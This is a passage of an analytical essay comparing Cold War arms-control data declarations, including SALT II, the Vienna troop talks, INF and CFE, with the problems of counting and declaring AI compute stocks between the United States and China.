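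The Ford administration considered postponing limits on the Backfire bomber and the shorter-range cruise missiles, according to a draft from the Ford Library. Carter offered a similar postponement in 1977, but the Soviets rejected it. The negotiators eventually dealt with the bomber outside the treaty. On 16 June 1979, two days before the signing in Vienna, Brezhnev handed Carter a written statement promising not to give the aircraft intercontinental range. He also confirmed that the Soviet Union would build no more than 30 a year. Carter replied that the United States considered these commitments essential to its obligations under the treaty, according to the exchange published by the Federation of American Scientists (1979).

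At 30 a year, the Soviets could add about 195 Backfire bombers before the treaty expired at the end of 1985. That was nearly as many as the 200 launchers they had given up at Vladivostok, and none would count towards their total. How much this mattered depended on the Backfire's range, which was disputed. If it could reach American cities only on a one-way flight, it was a poor substitute for an intercontinental bomber.

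### Was SALT II equal?

Article III of SALT II set the Vladivostok total of 2,400 at the outset and lowered it to 2,250 from 1 January 1981, according to *SALTII Vertrag*, Atomwaffen A-Z's German text of the treaty. The Soviets would have had to remove about 250 weapons and the Americans only about 30, mostly bombers in storage. The treaty met Jackson's standard if that standard is read as a count of launchers and bombers.

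Critics of SALT II said that counting launchers was the wrong test of equality. *SALT II Equality*, a column on the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly's website, argued that after the humiliation of the 1972 Interim Agreement, the administration could win approval only for a treaty that sounded equal. It claimed that the 1972 agreement had allowed the Americans two launchers for every three Soviet ones. That ratio is right for land-based missiles, but it was closer to three for every four when submarine-launched missiles are included.

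Lieutenant General Edward Rowny, the Joint Chiefs' representative at the talks, objected more specifically that the treaty would give the Soviets a three-to-one advantage in warheads on land-based missiles, according to the BBC. These warheads were the most suitable for destroying missiles in their silos. The 308 heavy Soviet missiles alone could carry 3,080 warheads, almost three for each of the 1,054 American silos. Rowny's ratio leaves out submarines and bombers, which carried most American warheads and gave the United States a lead in the overall number. His objection therefore mattered most to people who feared a surprise attack on the silos and doubted that the submarines would deter one.

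Military leaders had similar doubts in private. In the *Memorandum From the Acting Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Jones)*, General David Jones warned Defense Secretary Harold Brown that Soviet intercontinental strength would grow relative to America's into the early 1980s, even under limits like those in negotiation. He pointed in particular to weapons outside the 1,320 ceiling, because the Soviets were modernising all of theirs and the United States very few. Equal ceilings could not fix that because each side could still decide how much to improve the weapons it kept. When Jones, by then chairman, testified on the finished treaty in 1979, the Joint Chiefs supported it as a modest but useful step.

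The Heritage Foundation's *SALT II* traced the disagreement to different assumptions. Supporters believed that the two forces were essentially equal in power, so small differences between their parts did not matter, while opponents believed that the United States was falling behind, so even small differences mattered. No counting rule could satisfy both groups, because they disagreed about what the differences meant as well as how large they were.

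The Senate never voted on the treaty. The treaty was already in difficulty when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and Carter then asked the Senate to delay. Carter and later President Reagan still agreed to observe its terms as long as Moscow did, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. Reagan had called the treaty fatally flawed when he ran for president, but the United States did not abandon the limits until 1986.

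## How did Moscow come to exchange figures on its own forces?

The Soviet Union first gave the United States official totals for its own strategic weapons during the SALT II negotiations, by which time American satellites had found most of them. It disclosed much less in Vienna, where NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact negotiated over their armies in Central Europe from 1973 to 1989. The two sides never agreed on how many soldiers the Warsaw Pact had there. The Soviet Union made full declarations, with inspectors to check them, only under Mikhail Gorbachev, with the treaties of 1987 and 1990.

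### The refusal of Open Skies

At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange blueprints of their armed forces and let each other photograph their territory from the air. The offer became known as Open Skies. Boulden explains in *Open Skies* that Eisenhower wanted to test whether Moscow was serious about disarmament and, if it accepted, to learn what the Soviets were keeping secret.

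Both countries had the same duties, but the Soviet Union had more left to reveal. Soviet analysts could already read American newspapers, budgets and congressional hearings, while American analysts had few such sources on the closed Soviet society. According to *Eisenhower presents his open skies plan*, Soviet leaders also did not want others to know how far their country was behind the United States.

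Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, turned the idea down at the buffet that evening. The American diplomat Bohlen (1955) recorded his objections in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*. Khrushchev said the exchange would merely let each side's intelligence services confirm the fragmentary information they had, while leaving armaments as they were or even letting them grow. He wanted reductions first. Eisenhower reminded Marshal Zhukov how much he would have given during the war for good aerial photographs of enemy positions, and Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed that this was true in wartime. Photographs detailed enough to rule out a surprise attack could also be used to plan one.

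Washington tried to make the offer more balanced. On 7 October it proposed extending the flights to other countries, which would have opened American bases overseas to Soviet cameras, according to a chronology in the document archive of ICAAD, a human-rights organisation. Moscow still refused, so it was probably more concerned about exposing its own territory than about the limited coverage of American forces.

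Secrecy was useful to Moscow, but it could not last. After the refusal, both countries developed reconnaissance "separately and in secret", according to UC Santa Barbara's *The Cold War Setting*. American U-2 aircraft began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956, and the first successful photographic satellite followed in 1960. Secrecy also had a drawback for Moscow, as the American rush to build missiles in the late 1950s showed. By 1972 Moscow had accepted satellite observation of much that it had refused to let aircraft observe. In that year's Interim Agreement, each government promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means of verification, which included satellites.

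### From American estimates to an agreed data base

In the first SALT talks, the negotiators worked largely from American figures for both sides' forces. Paul Nitze, a member of the American delegation, recalled in American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Paul Nitze, 1987* (1987) that the Americans had said how far any agreement could go would depend on how much the two sides told each other about their forces and plans. He said the Soviets preferred to talk about how completely they would destroy an attacker.

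Soviet officials kept military facts from each other as well as from foreigners. The journalist John Newhouse reported in 1973 that General Nikolai Ogarkov had taken an American delegate aside and told him there was no need to discuss Soviet weapons in front of the civilians on the Soviet delegation. A Soviet diplomat, apparently Anatoly Dobrynin, the ambassador in Washington, later said that even top ambassadors had not known their own country's military doctrine, according to a transcript at the National Security Archive. A declaration would therefore have revealed military facts to other Soviet officials, and the armed forces would have lost control over information that gave them influence.

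The Interim Agreement let Moscow avoid giving figures for its land-based launchers, because American analysts could check the freeze by looking for new silos, whatever the total. SALT II required both sides to come down to a common ceiling, so they had to agree on each side's starting total.

The two governments agreed in a memorandum on the size of their forces as of 1 November 1978. Each chief negotiator then signed a separate declaration of what his country possessed on 18 June 1979, the day the treaty was signed. The Federation of American Scientists publishes both texts, and the totals below are sums of the declared categories.

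| Declared on 18 June 1979 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based missiles | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| – of these, for missiles with MIRVs | 550 | 608 |
| Launchers for submarine-based missiles | 656 | 950 |
| – of these, for missiles with MIRVs | 496 | 144 |
| Heavy bombers | 573 | 156 |
| Total launchers and bombers | 2,283 | 2,504 |

Washington learned very little from these totals. Based on its own 1972 estimates, it had expected the Soviet Union to have at most 2,358 missile launchers under the Interim Agreement, and Moscow now declared 2,348. In November 1977 Secretary of State Cyrus Vance had told a closed session, later published in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978), that the treaty would make the Soviets dismantle about 300 weapons. His figure was close to the roughly 250 implied by the declared total and the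 final ceiling, which was still being negotiated when he spoke.

A satellite cannot see how many warheads sit on a missile inside a silo. The negotiators therefore agreed to count every launcher of a given type as having MIRVs if one side had tested that type with them. The United States followed the tests with radars and listening posts, so even the figures for MIRVs largely repeated what Washington could work out on its own. Between November and June, the Soviet figure for launchers with MIRVs rose from 704 to 752, while the total number of launchers stayed the same.

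The declaration contained no locations, warhead numbers or stocks of spare missiles, and neither side could send inspectors to check it. Both SALT agreements relied on national technical means, such as satellites, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. One Soviet entry was harder to confirm because, by declaring that all 1,398 of its land-based launchers were fixed, Moscow also declared that it had no mobile ones, which are much easier to hide. In 1984 the Reagan administration accused Moscow of a probable violation involving a mobile missile, the SS-16, but admitted that the evidence was ambiguous.

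The Soviet leaders' reasons for agreeing are less well documented than the figures they declared. An American SALT II negotiator told the Boston broadcaster WGBH that Soviet ministries had no joint working groups, so only the Politburo could settle their disputes. He had also heard that Brezhnev had overruled his military advisers to accept equal ceilings at Vladivostok and badly wanted them in a treaty. So Brezhnev had a personal reason to declare the figures that such a treaty required, and his generals could hardly claim that the Americans would learn much from those figures.

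A Soviet negotiator supposedly remarked that the exchange had repealed four hundred years of Russian history. The often-repeated line is hard to trace, and it exaggerates how much Moscow gave away. In 1955 the Americans had only fragmentary information about Soviet forces, and Khrushchev refused to confirm it. By 1979 their information was nearly complete, so Moscow lost far less by confirming it.

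### The missing soldiers in Central Europe

The talks in Vienna covered troops in seven countries: the two Germanies, Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Poland and Czechoslovakia. NATO wanted each alliance to come down to about 700,000 ground troops, or 900,000 including air forces. The Warsaw Pact claimed that the two sides' forces were already balanced, so it proposed that both cut by the same percentage, about 17%, and saw no need to agree on figures first.

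In November 1973, NATO presented estimates of 925,000 ground troops for the Warsaw Pact and 777,000 for itself. According to Brady's *Negotiating European Security* (1981), the Pact gave no figures until June 1976. NATO updated its estimates that December, and its figures for 1 January 1976 differed widely from the Pact's.

| Warsaw Pact forces in Central Europe, January 1976 | Ground | Air | Both together |
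|---|---|---|---|
| By NATO's estimate | 962,000 | 200,000 | 1,162,000 |
| By the Pact's own figures | 805,000 | 182,300 | 987,300 |
| Gap between the two | 157,000 | 17,700 | 174,700 |

The size of the Pact's cut depended on whose figures were used. To reach a ceiling of 700,000 ground troops on each side, the Pact would have had to remove about 262,000 soldiers by NATO's count but only 105,000 by its own. NATO would have had to remove about 91,000. The two sides' cuts would therefore have been nearly equal by the Pact's count, but by NATO's count the Pact would have had to remove almost three soldiers for every one NATO removed.

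Part of the gap came from different counting rules. NATO counted everyone in army uniform, while the Pact counted people who did work that ground forces normally did. NATO's total could therefore include a uniformed conscript who built roads, even if the Pact's did not. Drawing on a congressional report, *Limiting Conventional Forces in Europe* (Bowman, 1985) attributes about 80,000 of the difference to Polish troops whom the Pact did not regard as active combat forces. Smaller differences over East German and Czechoslovak troops could have come from definitions or from ordinary errors in Western intelligence. But about 50,000 Soviet soldiers, enough for more than four divisions, remained unexplained.

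Western estimates were not stable either. In July 1973, two National Security Council staff members warned Kissinger that the data behind the American position was "turning to jelly", according to *MBFR, September 1973–January 1977*. The CIA had just found 70,000, and possibly 120,000, more Soviet ground troops in the area. The revision equalled 15 to 26% of the 460,000 Soviet troops NATO counted that November. In an August 1976 briefing, the CIA (1976) put Pact ground forces at 950,000, which was 12,000 below the figure NATO presented four months later.

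Equipment was easier to count than soldiers. The CIA (1974) and the Pentagon's intelligence agency raised their estimate of Pact tanks in the area from 15,500 to 16,000, or about 3%. A photograph can show a tank outside its shed, but not how many beds in a barracks are occupied. Moscow could understate its soldiers by a sixth without Washington noticing, which it could not have done with its launchers in SALT II. Leaving soldiers out of the count also reduced the number it would have to withdraw.

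NATO thought the two sides could find the source of the gap by comparing figures division by division. The Pact replied that NATO was using the dispute to learn how Eastern forces were organised. Both could have been right, since the figures needed to settle the question were also useful for planning a war. In March 1978 the alliances exchanged more detailed figures, which showed that the largest differences were in Soviet and Polish forces. After an update for January 1980, a gap of about 150,000 ground troops remained.

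The dispute continued after the East made a large concession. In June 1978 the Pact accepted NATO's ceiling of 700,000, but only if NATO accepted the Pact's figures. Using those figures would have reduced the required Eastern cut by more than half, so NATO refused. Christoph Bluth of the University of Leeds, using newly available archives, found that the Eastern side had tried to preserve its advantages while limiting West Germany's forces. This makes it less likely that the dispute was only an innocent disagreement over definitions.

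The talks faced other obstacles besides the data dispute. The Pact wanted a limit on the West German army in particular, and NATO wanted inspections that the Pact called an excuse for spying. Neither alliance had been very eager to negotiate. Moscow had agreed to the talks in return for a European security conference, and the Nixon administration used them to resist demands in Congress to withdraw American troops. Both sides could therefore tolerate an unresolved argument about numbers.

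### Larger declarations and larger cuts

In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It was the first treaty to provide for a full and detailed exchange of data on the weapons and reliable checks on their destruction, according to the Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies' *Nuclear Arms Reduction*. The parties listed their missiles, launchers and sites, and inspectors then visited the sites to check the lists. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

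A false declaration was less useful under a ban than under a ceiling. With a ceiling of 700,000 soldiers, inspectors who found a soldier could not tell whether he was over the limit, and a state that understated its starting figure had to send fewer people home. Under a ban, any missile found later was a violation, whatever the starting figure had been. A state that left missiles off its list also had to keep them out of training and hidden from inspectors for as long as the treaty lasted.

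The Soviet list still left out some missiles. Because the count was based on ownership, it could omit weapons held by allies. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23 missiles, a type covered by the ban, and Moscow was found to have supplied them to Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria too. Soviet officials maintained that they had transferred the missiles before the treaty and no longer owned them. Washington considered this bad faith.

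For conventional forces, the change began on 30 January 1989, when the Warsaw Pact published detailed figures for both alliances. The figures took up a page of Pravda, as the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data* reported. The Pact said it had 59,470 tanks, about 8,000 more than NATO had estimated, and 71,560 artillery pieces, compared with NATO's estimate of 43,400. It still claimed "rough parity", partly by counting 30,690 NATO tanks when NATO reported having 16,424.

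Definitions again explained many of the differences. The Pact counted light tanks, guns of 75 millimetres or more and naval personnel, while NATO counted only main battle tanks and guns of 100 millimetres or more, and left out naval personnel. Each side's definitions worked in its own favour. General John Galvin, NATO's supreme commander, rejected the claim of parity but welcomed the better understanding of each side's perspective, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sees Massaging of Numbers in Warsaw Pact Data*. An American official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks* called the figures "in the right ballpark".

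New negotiations opened in Vienna that March and produced the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in November 1990. Negotiators had switched from limiting soldiers to limiting equipment, which inspectors could find and count. The treaty limited each alliance to 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces and 30,000 armoured combat vehicles between the Atlantic and the Urals, with lower limits for aircraft and helicopters.

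The ceilings were also low enough that the dispute over numbers no longer decided who would cut more. The Pact would have had to remove about 39,000 tanks and NATO about 11,000 by the Pact's published figures, compared with about 31,500 and none by NATO's. These comparisons are rough because the treaty used its own definitions, but the Pact faced a much larger cut either way. The parties destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons by the end of 1995, most of them from former Warsaw Pact armies.

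Moscow kept some advantages. Before the signing, it moved tens of thousands of tanks, armoured vehicles and guns east of the Urals, outside the treaty's area, so that it had less to declare and destroy. It then assigned three army divisions to coastal defence under the navy and argued that their equipment did not count. Even with inspections, this revived the old dispute over which forces to count, which had earlier been about soldiers' uniforms. Other parties objected, and the dispute was not settled until June 1991.

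### Treaty design or Gorbachev?

Treaty design improved at about the same time as the Soviet leadership changed, so their effects are hard to separate. In November 1981, Reagan proposed much the same ban on intermediate-range missiles that Gorbachev accepted in 1987, offering to cancel planned American missiles if Moscow scrapped its own. Brezhnev's government refused, and Soviet negotiators walked out two years later, so the design alone had not been enough. But Gorbachev also had more to gain than Brezhnev, because the American missiles were in Europe by 1987 and a ban would remove them.

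The political change under Gorbachev is clearest in the concessions Moscow made without a treaty. In 1986 his government accepted inspections of military exercises on Soviet soil, after decades of treating inspectors as spies. In December 1988 he announced a cut of 500,000 men, more than a tenth of the Soviet army, and the withdrawal of six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A government that wanted to keep its advantage would not have agreed to such cuts under any counting rule.

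Two other cases suggest that the design of an agreement mattered. Brezhnev, who offered no general openness, declared his strategic weapons in 1979 because SALT II required him to disclose little that Washington did not already know. In the old Vienna talks, by contrast, NATO dropped its demand for agreed figures in December 1985, nine months after Gorbachev took office, in return for stricter inspections. The talks still ended in February 1989 with nothing signed. The comparison is imperfect, because by then both alliances were preparing to negotiate about a larger area and had little reason to reach an agreement in the old talks.

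The Pact's defence ministers discussed their reasons in Warsaw in July 1988, six months before they published their figures. According to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media's *Summary of Discussion among Defense Ministers at the Political Consultative Committee Meeting* (1988), the Soviet minister, Dmitry Yazov, told them, "We can no longer hide anything." He said the data had to be exact because the opponent already knew it to within about 10,000 men and 1,000 tanks. He warned that Western intelligence would expose them before the whole world if the figures were too low, and that inspectors would find out on the spot if they were too high.

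Yazov may have overestimated how much NATO knew, since its figure for Pact tanks differed from the published one by thousands. But his advice was based on his expectation that NATO would detect false figures. He also worried that a badly prepared publication would damage the Pact's prestige. Florian Siwicki, the Polish minister, wanted propaganda ready so that the West could not use the figures to start a new round of the arms race. None of the ministers spoke of openness as a good in itself. Fear of detection explains why they wanted accurate figures once Moscow had decided to publish, but the political leadership made that decision.

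## How far do the SALT disputes carry over to counting compute?

Each of the main SALT disputes over what to count has a counterpart in AI compute. The number of chips, like the number of launchers, is a poor measure of capability, and American data centres abroad raise some of the same questions as American bombers in Europe did. But Soviet and American forces were close to equal overall, and each side led in something it could trade. The United States leads in compute by almost every measure, so the choice of counting rule usually affects the size of its lead but not who is ahead.

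### Chip numbers, performance and power

Counting chips would resemble counting launchers, and adding up the chips' performance would resemble measuring throw-weight. The results can differ widely, as they do for two government supercomputers in the data behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. China's Sunway OceanLight, the leading system of 2021, had about 108,000 chips. The American system Frontier, which led a year later, had about 38,000 chips but 2.4 times the performance, at about 14,600 H100-equivalents against 6,000.

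Whether a chip count favors China or the United States depends on how the two governments use it. In a simple declaration, it would make China look closer to the United States, since Nvidia's expected 2026 output is four times Huawei's in chips but 26 times in computing power. Under a ceiling on chips, the United States would gain because each of its chips is more powerful. The Soviet Union's heavy missiles gave it the same kind of advantage as long as negotiators counted launchers.

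A ceiling on chip numbers would also become looser every year. From 2019 to 2025, performance per chip in the leading systems rose about 1.6-fold a year. If that continued, a five-year freeze on numbers, like the 1972 freeze on missile launchers, would let a state increase its total performance about tenfold by replacing old chips with the newest ones. China would gain less from replacement as long as export controls kept it from buying the best chips.

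Compute negotiators have a common unit, which the SALT negotiators lacked for comparing bombers with missiles, but they would still have to choose a number format. An H100 performs twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, while some other chips cannot use the 8-bit format. Measured in operations a second, apparently in the 16-bit format, the American clusters in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* were 4.8 times as fast as the Chinese ones. The same researchers also converted each cluster to H100-equivalents using the shortest format its chips support, which gave 850,000 for the United States and 110,000 for China, a ratio of 7.7 to 1. Switching from the 16-bit format to the shortest supported one lowers the American total by about 8% and the Chinese total by more than 40%.

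The two governments could instead declare electrical power in megawatts, which outsiders can estimate from cooling equipment and power lines. This would help a state that wanted to make its less efficient chips look impressive. Frontier and a cluster that Meta opened in 2024 both draw about 40 megawatts, but Meta's has 1.7 times the performance.

### Data centres abroad and allied compute

In 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced a five-gigawatt campus of AI data centres in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 will build the campus and operate it with several American companies, according to an official announcement in Epoch AI's data on large clusters. Counting by territory or builder would assign the campus to the United Arab Emirates, while counting by user could assign much of it to the United States. Washington would gain from leaving the campus out of the American count,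 as it gained from leaving its forward-based systems out of SALT.

The parallel is weaker on geography. Moscow objected to American aircraft in Europe because they could reach Soviet cities from there. Distance hardly matters for compute, since a company can train a model in Abu Dhabi and use it anywhere. Location matters mainly because it determines whose laws apply and who can cut off the power. A Chinese negotiator who wanted to count the Abu Dhabi campus toward the American total would have to argue that Americans control it.

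China also uses compute abroad and rents some of it from American companies, as ByteDance does with its cluster in Malaysia. By ChinaTalk's April estimates, counting compute by user rather than by location would raise China's total by more than half. Washington might want to count by user in Malaysia and by location in Abu Dhabi, and Beijing might want the reverse. Washington and Moscow were similarly inconsistent about medium-range bombers in the 1970s.

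Counting by user would also be the hardest rule to apply. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks ownership, but most developers of the leading models don't own the chips they use. Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) adds separate estimates of use, but these cover five developers rather than whole countries. If one government counted by owner and the other by user, the Malaysian cluster would appear in both totals, whereas no missile could appear in both declarations of 1979.

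Allied compute would give Beijing a stronger numerical complaint than Moscow had about British and French submarines. The 144 allied launchers that Moscow wanted to take into account equalled 6% of the Soviet total in 1972. In early 2025, the known clusters in the European Union had about 50,000 H100-equivalents, which was 6% of the American total but 45% of the Chinese total. The compute data cover only a tenth to a fifth of the world's large clusters, so these last two percentages are rough.

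Beijing's complaint would be weaker in other ways. British and French submarines carried nuclear weapons that could strike the Soviet Union, while a European cluster may be running a bank's software. Some European data centres also belong to American companies, so a rule covering both overseas and allied compute would have to avoid counting them twice. However, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* adds that Washington could withhold chips from foreign projects that threatened its lead. Beijing could argue that this gives Washington some control over allied compute, and that the count should therefore include it.

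### Commercial clouds that an army can rent

The SALT negotiators argued over the Soviet Backfire bomber because it could serve in a European war or perhaps attack the United States. Commercial clouds raise the same problem on a larger scale, since a company can rent the same chips to an online shop one week and to an army the next. Epoch AI explains that Google divides its chips among its AI laboratory, its other services and outside cloud customers. A count of military compute could include only the chips that the armed forces rent today, or every chip they might requisition in a war.

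The category of weapons whose status was uncertain was fairly small in SALT. The Backfire bombers that the Soviet Union could add before the treaty expired equalled about 8% of the launchers and bombers it declared. Commercial chips make up most of the American stock, so whether they are counted as military would determine nearly the whole total.

Brezhnev settled the Backfire question with a written promise to limit the bomber's range and production. A similar promise for compute might cap the commercial computing capacity that each side's armed forces rent. But an aircraft's range depends on physical features, such as its fuel tanks and refuelling equipment, and the Soviet state controlled every factory that built the Backfire. A chip looks the same whoever rents it, so to check the promise, each government would need the other's contracts and usage records, which are more sensitive than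 a count of chips.

The United States would prefer to count only chips that the armed forces own or use exclusively, while China would prefer to count any cloud that an army could use, because American companies run the largest ones. A compromise might classify each cloud by its main customers, but that would also favour the United States. MERICS's *Chinese telcos join rush to build AI models despite chip shortage* reports that the clouds of China's state telecom operators mainly serve the government and state-owned companies. Those clouds would therefore count as state compute, while Amazon's and Microsoft's probably would not.

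### Better algorithms and multiple warheads

A missile with ten warheads took up one silo, just like a missile with one warhead. A better algorithm can likewise make a chip more useful without changing the number of chips counted. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States has 75 units of compute and China has 5. If Chinese researchers halve the computation needed to train a given model, their 5 units can do the work that previously took 10, but China still declares 5.

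If American companies learn the same method, their 75 units can do the work of 150 and the ratio goes back to 15 to 1. A shared improvement therefore doesn't distort a comparison of two stocks, but it does weaken any fixed threshold, such as a rule against training runs above 10^26 operations, because both sides can build a more capable model while staying below it. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, adds that models can gain abilities without a new training run if they compute for longer before answering. A limit on training runs wouldn't cover these gains, but a count of chips would at least include the hardware that does the extra work.

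The SALT II rules on multiple warheads relied on flight tests, which each side could watch. A company can test a new algorithm inside its own data centre, where satellites cannot see it, and then install it on all its chips through a software update. Nobody knows how large the improvement could be, so negotiators couldn't safely assume a worst case, as the SALT negotiators did with ten warheads.

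New kinds of hardware could also make a counting rule obsolete. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, recall that before the First World War governments had banned projectiles that released poison gas, but the wording technically allowed Germany to release chlorine from canisters at Ypres. If two governments defined an AI chip by the features of current chips, a later design could similarly escape the count.

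### State-owned compute or all compute?

If the two governments declared only state-owned compute, Washington would leave out nearly all the hardware behind the US lead. Beijing would also leave out a lot, because private companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent currently dominate Chinese AI, according to an analyst quoted in RCR Wireless' *China's reported AIDC plan could put telcos at center of AI ecosystem*. The largest uncertainty is whether China's state telecom operators would count as part of the state.

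Published figures for these operators don't agree. Caixin Global's *China’s Telecom Industry Stalls as Traditional Revenue Dries Up* (2026) puts the telecom industry's AI computing capacity at 94.4 exaflops, about 6% of the official national total. But TelecomLead's *China Mobile Reports Stable Revenue Growth in 2025* gives 92.5 exaflops for China Mobile alone. A summary of China Telecom's *China Telecom Co Ltd 2025 Annual Report with Sustainability Disclosures* lists another 91 exaflops, "self-owned and accessed". Together the two companies would have nearly 12% of the national total. "Accessed" capacity may belong to someone else, which could explain part of the discrepancy.

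Including the operators could even put China ahead on state-owned compute. If the figures use the 16-bit format, the operators have between 95,000 and 186,000 H100-equivalents, while the Energy Department's El Capitan and Frontier together have about 59,000. The comparison shows that the definition of one category of company could reverse the result, but it doesn't establish which country is ahead, because it leaves out both countries' armed forces and intelligence agencies, as well as newer American government systems.

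China's state-owned share may also grow. Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) reports a five-year plan for data centres, with state firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom running most of them. The Standard cautioned that the plan was in early discussions, and Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) noted that officials had announced the same level of investment in January 2025. The plan averages $59 billion a year, about a twelfth of what large American technology companies expect to spend in 2026.

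Ownership of private Chinese AI companies is also hard to establish. WireScreen's *China and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traced 18.1% of the developer Moonshot's Beijing company to eighteen government bodies, none of which is listed as a direct shareholder. DeepSeek, another leading developer, is now partly state-owned, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. A rule that counted majority state-owned companies would probably exclude Moonshot, while one that counted any state shareholding would include both firms.

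Declaring all compute in each jurisdiction would shift most of the burden to the United States, which would have to collect figures from private companies without a general reporting rule. China already publishes a national total, and a state platform monitors 1,129 computing facilities, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026). China's National Data Administration ranks the country second in the world, which casts further doubt on the statistic that put it ahead of the United States.

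The table shows which side would probably prefer each rule. A government might choose differently if it cared more about protecting military secrets than about the size of the gap.

| Counting rule | SALT counterpart | Main omission | Who would probably prefer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Launchers | Performance of each chip | China in a declaration, the United States under a ceiling |
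| Total performance | Throw-weight | Quality of algorithms and software | The United States in a declaration, China under a ceiling |
| Chips on national territory | Excluding forward-based systems | Compute abroad | Each side for its own overseas compute |
| Chips by user | Including forward-based systems | Little, if records are complete | Each side for its rival's overseas compute |
| Allied chips included | British and French forces | Little | China |
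| Dedicated military chips | Excluding the Backfire | Clouds the armed forces could use | The United States |
| State-owned chips only | None | Most American compute | The United States, though it would expose the government's share |
| All chips in a jurisdiction | None | Compute abroad | China |

### How accurate would the figures have to be?

The same percentage error is a much larger amount of compute in a larger stock. With the illustrative stocks of 75 units for the United States and 5 for China, a 5% error in the American figure is 3.75 units, or three-quarters of China's whole stock. A 5% error in the Chinese figure is only 0.25 units. Washington would have to get its own total right to within a third of 1% to keep its error that small.

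An agreement could require the same percentage accuracy from both sides, but this would let the side with more chips leave far more of them out of its declaration. If it instead allowed both sides the same absolute error of one unit, the United States would have to keep its error below 1.3%, while China could be wrong by 20%. The SALT II negotiators didn't have this problem because the two sides' declared totals were similar. An error of 5% would have been 114 weapons for the United States and 125 for the Soviet Union.

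How much the error matters depends on what the two governments have agreed. If the declaration sets no limits, 3.75 undeclared units would raise the American total from 75 to 78.75. The ratio to China's stock would rise from 15:1 to just under 16:1, which would hardly change anyone's plans.

Counting errors matter much more after deep cuts. In one example, published on an online forum, a state must destroy 90% of its chips, but its rival has missed 5% of the stock. Of every 100 chips, the state should keep 10, but it also keeps the 5 uncounted ones, which leaves it with 50% more than intended. (If the cut applied only to the 95 chips the rival knew about, 14.5 would remain, or 45% more.) After a 20% cut, the same 5 chips would put the state only about 6% above its permitted 80.

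The error would matter even more if the two countries agreed to limit themselves to China's level of 5 units. With 3.75 undeclared units, the United States would have 8.75, or 75% more than China, under an agreement meant to make them equal.

Even 5% accuracy would be hard for outside analysts such as Epoch AI's, who infer holdings from sales revenue. Their estimate for the chips Google designs itself has an uncertainty interval of about 18% either way. Google presumably knows the number much more precisely, so it could declare it accurately, but a rival would have trouble confirming it.

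Official Chinese figures also vary widely. Sinolytics, a consultancy, put China's capacity at 788 exaflops in the 16-bit format in mid-2025, about half the government's figure for the end of the year. Capacity may have doubled in six months, or the two counts may use different definitions. An American analyst couldn't tell which from these figures alone.

Even a perfect figure would soon be out of date. A stock growing 2.5-fold a year, the recent pace of chip sales, would increase by 5% in less than three weeks. The two governments would therefore have to agree on the exact date their figures describe and on when a new chip starts to count.

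They would also have to decide how much error to accept, which is partly a political choice. In Daley's example from early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to help enforce a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Scientists could estimate how often an underground explosion might pass for an earthquake, but they couldn't say how much of that risk a government should tolerate. The treaty signed later that year didn't ban underground tests.

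### What made missiles easier

The totals that Washington and Moscow declared in 1979 were within about 10% of each other, so both could accept a common ceiling with fairly modest cuts. If the United States has a stock of 75 and China has 5, a ceiling at the Chinese level would require the United States to scrap 93% of its compute, while a ceiling at the American level would allow China's stock to grow fifteenfold. Equal percentage cuts would leave the ratio unchanged, which would suit the United States but probably not China.

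Near-equality also gave both superpowers a reason to negotiate, since neither expected to escape the other's weapons. Daley warns that AI may offer no similar reason for restraint if a lead can become permanent. A leading state that expected a permanent lead would have little reason to warn its rival early about what it was doing. The United States was bargaining from a different position in 1972, because only the Soviet Union was then adding launchers.

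A comparison with state-owned missiles would have been much closer in 2019, when governments and universities owned about 60% of the computing power in the clusters that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers. By 2025 their share had fallen to about 15%, and companies owned about 80%. The 15% may be too high, because governments publish more about their systems than companies do. Brezhnev could order his ministries to produce figures for Soviet missiles, but an American president would need a law or the companies' cooperation to declare most American chips.

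Missile forces also changed slowly enough for negotiators to keep up. The total that Moscow declared in June 1979 was the same as it had been seven and a half months earlier. A stock of compute growing 2.5-fold a year would increase by almost 80% in that time.

A government that scrapped a missile gave up military power but little else. Chips, however, earn money as long as customers want them, and Epoch AI thinks the laboratories that build the leading models probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. A ceiling on compute would therefore also affect many businesses that are not competing to build those models.

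Another advantage of the Soviet-American treaties, according to Lamberth and Scharre, is that only two governments had to agree to them. The same is partly true of compute today, since the United States and China hold most of it. But both use data centres in other countries, whose governments could refuse to provide information about them.

A declaration avoids some of these problems because it doesn't require equality or force anyone to scrap chips. But compute is privately owned and growing rapidly, so a declaration of it is still harder to produce than a list of missiles.

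### Is counting AI a category error?

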